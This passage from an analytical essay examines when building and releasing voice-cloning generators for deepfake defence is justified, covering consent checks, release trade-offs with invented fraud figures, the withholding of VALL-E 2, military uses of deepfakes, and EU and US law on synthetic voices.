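Sellers can argue that revenue from cloning pays for defence. Resemble developed a watermark and a speaker-matching tool while it was selling voices, and released both as open source. But detection companies can now raise money without selling cloning. Besides the investment in Modulate, the accounting firm KPMG has bought a minority stake in Reality Defender, as Burt (2026) reports in *KPMG investment in Reality Defender backs hiring spree to fight deepfakes*. The argument also depends on how much of the money goes to defence, since a cloning company that spends most of its revenue on a more expressive generator can't count all of that revenue as funding for defence.

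A better reply is that voice cloning has legitimate uses. OpenAI's partners used Voice Engine to translate videos in the original speaker's voice and to give people who can't speak a less robotic voice. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute used a video from a school project to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. These uses could justify building and selling a generator even if it didn't help with detection.

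These examples don't justify selling the technology without a serious consent check, since the people in them could all be asked. But a patient who has lost her speech may be unable to read OpenAI's consent sentence aloud. The company could let her doctors confirm her consent instead, and keep the check for everyone else.

Sellers can also correctly say that a motive doesn't refute an argument. Advice to call customers back is just as sound when it comes from a company that profits from fear of voice clones. The motive matters when outsiders have to take the company's word for something, like the results of a private test or the importance of an unreleased prototype. In those cases the company should either publish the evidence or accept that others will discount the claim.

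### Signs of need and signs of interest

Customers and regulators can't observe a company's motives, but they can judge it by what it is willing to give up. The most informative signs are choices that would lose money for a company that cared mainly about sales. A statement of principles is weaker evidence because any company can publish one.

One sign that a company builds impersonation systems for defense is that it gives samples to rival detector companies, free and before each release. If its purpose is to help detectors keep up, it should want every detector company to have the recordings. A company that sells its own detector loses an advantage by sharing them, so its decision is better evidence of its motives.

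The results of safeguards are more useful to judge than spending on them, because a budget can include publicity and tools that don't work. In April 2026, US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). In her letter to ElevenLabs (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), she asked how many attempts to clone someone without consent the company had detected, and how many of those it caught before producing the clone. She also asked how often the block on public figures' voices works, how many users the company has banned for scams and how it keeps them from coming back.

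A company that takes misuse seriously would want these numbers for its own use, but a high count of blocked attempts could mean either that the filter is good or that the service attracts many impostors. The share of detected attempts that the company caught before producing a clone is more informative, though it leaves out those it never noticed. Outside testers could estimate the missed attempts by trying to clone volunteers without completing the consent check.

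Another sign is that the generator has features a detector doesn't need. Chatterbox Turbo can add coughs, laughs and chuckles, and Resemble says on its *Chatterbox TTS* download page that it built the model mainly for voice agents that respond quickly. The Decoder reports that the model starts speaking in under 150 milliseconds. That speed is useful to a call centre but makes no difference to a detector trained on finished recordings. A security tester might need that speed for live calls, and emotional fakes could help detectors recognise a fake relative in tears. But a company that gives these reasons should be able to name the test or detector that uses each feature. If it can't, the most likely explanation is that customers wanted the feature.

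It also helps to know whether the company recommends protection it doesn't sell. Adaptive Security, for example, advises verifying requests through a separate channel, even though a bank that followed this advice strictly might decide it needed fewer simulated calls. OpenAI's advice to abandon voice authentication is weaker evidence of disinterest, because OpenAI had no voice authentication sales to lose.

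A defensive project should have a stopping point. If a company makes fakes because its detector misses a certain kind, it can stop once the detector catches them or once more fakes no longer help. If it keeps improving the generator after that, it needs another reason. That reason may be a good one, such as better voices for patients, but the company should then defend the work on those grounds, not as a way to improve detection.

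## Does a case for building also cover release, sale or other uses?

A company with a good defensive reason to build a voice generator still has to decide who else may use it. It could keep the generator in its laboratory, lend it to vetted researchers, sell access or publish the files. A common defence of selling or publishing is that comparable tools already exist, so one more adds little danger. This is sometimes true, but supporting it requires evidence of how the new tool compares with existing ones and how many people will use it.

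### Small risks and many users

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to test such claims for AI models that anyone can download. The assessor identifies the threat, works out what harm and what defences exist without the new model, looks for evidence that the model adds harm, and considers how easily defences could adapt. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined left out part of this analysis. In their own preliminary assessments, they found that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but a lot in fake intimate images, because people could fine-tune the models to depict a particular victim and share the fine-tuned versions with non-experts. A new voice cloner can also target a particular person, but existing ones already can.

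The number of users matters as well as the quality of the tool. Suppose, using invented figures, that every 10,000 users of existing cloning tools commit 20 successful frauds a year. A company builds a slightly more convincing cloner, with which the same people would commit 22. Training on the new cloner's output lets the company's detector stop another 100 frauds a year. The extra harm is 2 frauds a year per 10,000 users, or 0.0002 multiplied by the number of users.

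| Who can use the cloner | Users | Extra frauds a year | Frauds the detector stops | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | 50 | 0.01 | 100 | About 100 fewer |
| Paying customers | 50,000 | 10 | 100 | 90 fewer |
| Anyone who downloads it | 5,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 more |

Release does more harm than good above 500,000 users, although the added risk per user is the same in every row. Selling to 50,000 customers adds 10 frauds and prevents none. The company can make its training recordings in the laboratory, so the detector stops the same 100 frauds whether or not the cloner has any customers. The sale looks like a net benefit only if those 100 frauds are counted in its favor. A company can credit the release with better detection only if outside users improve detectors in ways that its own staff could not.

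The example also assumes that everyone using the new cloner would otherwise have used another one. A free or simpler tool, such as the models Resemble AI still lets anyone download, may attract people who had never cloned a voice, and all their frauds would be additional. If one million of the five million users were new to voice cloning and committed fraud at the same rate as the rest, the number of extra frauds would rise from 1,000 to 3,000.

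The availability argument works best when the new cloner is no better than existing tools and brings in no new users. In that case, though, defenders could have used the existing tools. A better cloner may be worth building, but releasing it adds risk.

A defender might need a new voice generator to train a detector because its traces are unfamiliar, even if it sounds no more convincing than existing generators. The Hourglass image generator, for example, was new to BitMind's detector. But unfamiliar traces also help fakes get past detectors, so publishing the generator would help fraudsters until other companies had retrained their detectors. The builder could avoid most of that problem by sharing recordings with those companies and keeping the generator private.

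Kapoor and colleagues point out that an assessor can compare open release with a more restricted release as well as with the present situation. Anthropic, for example, restricted its release of Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison matters because a developer can cut off a customer but can't take back copies of a model it has published. Open models have advantages for research. For instance, companies often retire their commercial models, which makes experiments hard to repeat, while a downloaded model stays the same. A detection laboratory could get this benefit from a private copy that the maker agrees not to withdraw.

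### How fast can defenders act on a disclosure?

In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 and released them in stages, calling this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually warns the software's maker before telling the public. Supporters of open release, including Grover's developers, also drew on computer security to argue that defenders need to study a dangerous tool and that attackers will build their own anyway.

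Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether the comparison holds. They argue that publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have got it. It helps defenders only if the knowledge is also new to them, an effective fix exists, and they can spread it at a reasonable cost. Software often meets these conditions because programmers can write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Locks often don't, as in 2003, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system.

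Voice fraud exploits the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is useful and hard to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a case in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that detection solves the problem, since a company might have to monitor its calls, pay for the computing and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to discard their weaker fakes. When Grover's developers filtered its articles this way, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them.

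They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They reason from general features of AI rather than measurements, and they leave out the non-security benefits of publication. There is some evidence, though, that defenders react slowly to voice fraud, since some banks still accepted voices as proof of identity more than two years after a reporter's cloned voice got past Chase's check. A bank can switch off such a check with a single decision, but each family has to hear about safe words, agree on one and remember it under pressure.

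What a builder discloses also matters. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A scientific idea mainly helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one. Almost any fraudster could use a cloner with a simple website. A description of the traces that a new kind of generator leaves would help detector companies and relatively few criminals. For banks, just a warning that clones could pass their checks was enough to act on.

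Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" A company can object that it doesn't control the field and that its restraint protects nobody if its rivals publish. This objection is good when an equally capable cloner is already public, but much weaker when the company only expects one, because several laboratories could each cite the others' plans and all publish a system that none would otherwise have released.

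### Did withholding VALL-E 2 buy time?

In June 2024, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E 2, a system that clones voices from short recordings (Chen, Liu and colleagues, *VALL-E 2*, 2024). They asked 20 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely clips matched a sample of the speaker's voice. Clones averaged 4.61 and real recordings of the same people averaged 4.13. Real recordings can score lower because people don't sound the same every time they speak. An automated comparison scored the real recordings higher, at 0.779 compared with 0.643 for the clones, so the researchers' claim that the model matches human speech depends on the listeners' ratings.

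Microsoft's team called VALL-E 2 "purely a research project" and had no plans to put it in a product or widen public access. The team warned that people could use the model to fool voice identification or impersonate someone, but didn't explicitly give this as the reason for keeping it private.

A comparable model was public by October 2024. *MaskGCT* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) announced the release of its code and trained models. On recordings from LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection used for Microsoft's listening test, people rated MaskGCT's clones 0.28 points above real speech for similarity, and the automated score was also slightly higher for the clones. The two teams used different listeners and procedures, so the results don't show which model is better, but they are close enough to suggest that Microsoft's decision delayed public access to this level of quality by about four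 months at most.

Those months probably gave defenders little. Fraudsters could already buy clones from companies such as ElevenLabs, and the banks that still accepted voices in 2025 had not used the time to stop. Microsoft withheld the model, but the VALL-E 2 paper describes the method in detail and reports that training on 10,000 hours of speech worked almost as well as training on 50,000. A skilled team could learn a good deal from that. However, MaskGCT has a different design, and there is no sign that it depended on VALL-E 2's new techniques.

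This is therefore a weak test of restraint in general. It shows that a company gains little time by withholding one model when others are close behind. Others might take years to match a cloner far ahead of the field, and keeping it private would then protect people for longer.

Developers have since released more open speech models. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) lists at least nine with downloadable weights from between March 2025 and June 2026. In an English dialogue test in *MOSS-TTSD* (2026), all four open models copied voices more closely than ElevenLabs' Eleven v3, although Eleven v3 got fewer words wrong. The developers of one of the open models ran the test, but the result supports the claim that fraudsters no longer need a commercial service to clone a voice well.

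Two of the four were versions of a Microsoft model for long-form speech. On its page for *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft says it published the model on August 25, 2025, and removed the code on September 5 because it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". The page doesn't describe those uses. It still links to a trained version of the model, and other people have kept copies of the code. Microsoft says the model is for research and development only, but saying so could not stop anyone who had downloaded the model from using it for fraud.

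### From detection to military deception

An owner can also put a generator to a new use while keeping control of it. The US government had funded research on detecting deepfakes for years when its Special Operations Command asked suppliers in 2022 for a "next generation of 'deep fake' or other similar technology". Nishimura explains that the command wanted it for influence operations abroad.

She also describes how close the two kinds of work can be. Starting in 2022, the Air Force's research laboratories gave four contracts to DeepMedia, a company that sells a deepfake detector and software that translates people's speech in video. Its chief executive called the translator the company's "generation product". The contracts covered detection and translation, and Nishimura doesn't report that DeepMedia's work was used for deception. But a customer that first paid for detection could get a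 generator from the same company.

Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024) argue in *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* that democracies should largely avoid using deepfakes to deceive people. If a government lies about a foreign general, its own citizens may stop believing it about vaccines, and a guilty politician can more easily dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Most such deceptions will also come to light, through journalists, better detectors or officials who want the credit. Byman and colleagues allow rare exceptions, such as a deepfake aimed at a single leader to stop an imminent invasion. They think clearly labelled fakes that teach the public about the technology may also be acceptable.

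For any exception, they propose a review led by the White House, with the Defense, Justice, State and Treasury departments and the intelligence director's office. The reviewers would ask:

- whether the goal is acceptable and the deepfake is likely to achieve it
- who will see it, and how many people that is
- what harm it could do
- whether it is lawful at home and under international law
- how likely anyone is to trace it to the government

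A representative of civil society with security clearance would speak for the domestic public. Byman and colleagues give the example of a fake showing a foreign regime persecuting a minority. Security officials might welcome the damage to the regime and overlook the fear the fake would cause among members of that minority in the United States.

These are sensible questions, though the proposal doesn't say whether the civil society member could block a plan that every department supports. Few of them come up when a laboratory asks permission to train a detector, so approval for that work shouldn't carry over to deception, even when the software is identical. Technical limits can help enforce this boundary, for example by restricting the generator to the voices of volunteers who agreed to detection research.

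### What the law asks of a defensive builder

European law treats research and release differently. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it. The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on July 20, less than two weeks before the duty began. The Commission says providers can follow an official code of practice or show that other measures work equally well. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever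 is higher.

The Act exempts systems that people build and use solely for scientific research. This is useful to detector builders, because a detector trained on marked fakes might learn to recognise the mark instead of the synthetic speech. A university laboratory that keeps its generator to itself should qualify, but it is less clear whether a company does if it uses a generator to train a detector it sells. The exemption ends when someone puts the system to another use, and publishing the model as open source doesn't avoid Article 50. A builder who relies on the exemption therefore has a practical reason to record what the generator is for and who has used it, although the exemption doesn't require such records or a locked laboratory.

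Article 50 also affects staff training. Anyone who uses a system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, even if the resemblance to a real person is inexact. William Fry, a law firm, notes that people must be able to understand the disclosure without a detection tool. The disclosure must come no later than the listener's first exposure, so a surprise call in a finance director's cloned voice appears to break the rule, since announcing the fake would defeat the test. The article has exceptions for authorised crime-fighting and lighter duties for art and satire, but no general exception for security exercises. A European employer could avoid the problem by using a human caller.

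American rules depend more on whether the imitated person agreed. States are adopting more laws on AI impersonation, with both civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Wiley's *Is This Real?* (September 2026). Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice against unauthorised commercial use. It also makes distributors liable for tools whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. The law protects some news, commentary and scholarship but has no specific exemption for security testing. The maker of a general voice cloner can argue that most customers clone voices with permission. That argument would be harder for a company that markets its product as a way to impersonate people, even if all its customers were security testers.

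The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right nationwide. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, 2026, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*). Some senators had concerns about free speech, which they expected to resolve before the full Senate voted (Law360, *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*). As of July, that vote had not taken place. If the bill doesn't pass both houses before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A builder with written permission from everyone whose voice the system copies would face much less legal risk under the Act.

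Since April 2024, the Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule has banned falsely posing as a business or government body in commerce. In February 2024, the agency proposed extending the ban to impersonating individuals, and to companies that supply tools they know, or have reason to know, people are using for such scams. The rule does not expressly exempt research, but a bank that tests its own staff has permission to use its own name. A security company that called the bank's customers in the bank's name without being hired to do so would be much closer to what the rule forbids.

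None of these rules specifies how securely a company must store a cloner or how long it must keep a record of its users. The clearest record-keeping duties come from research on human subjects. Nishimura argues that the law already requires the US Defense Department to treat its deepfake work as such research. If it did, a contractor would have to keep consent documents that explain the research well enough for people to decide whether to take part, and the military laboratory's ethics board would have to review them. She expects the added paperwork to be minimal. A private company could keep the same documents voluntarily, and they would show whether a later sale or military use went beyond what the speakers had agreed to.
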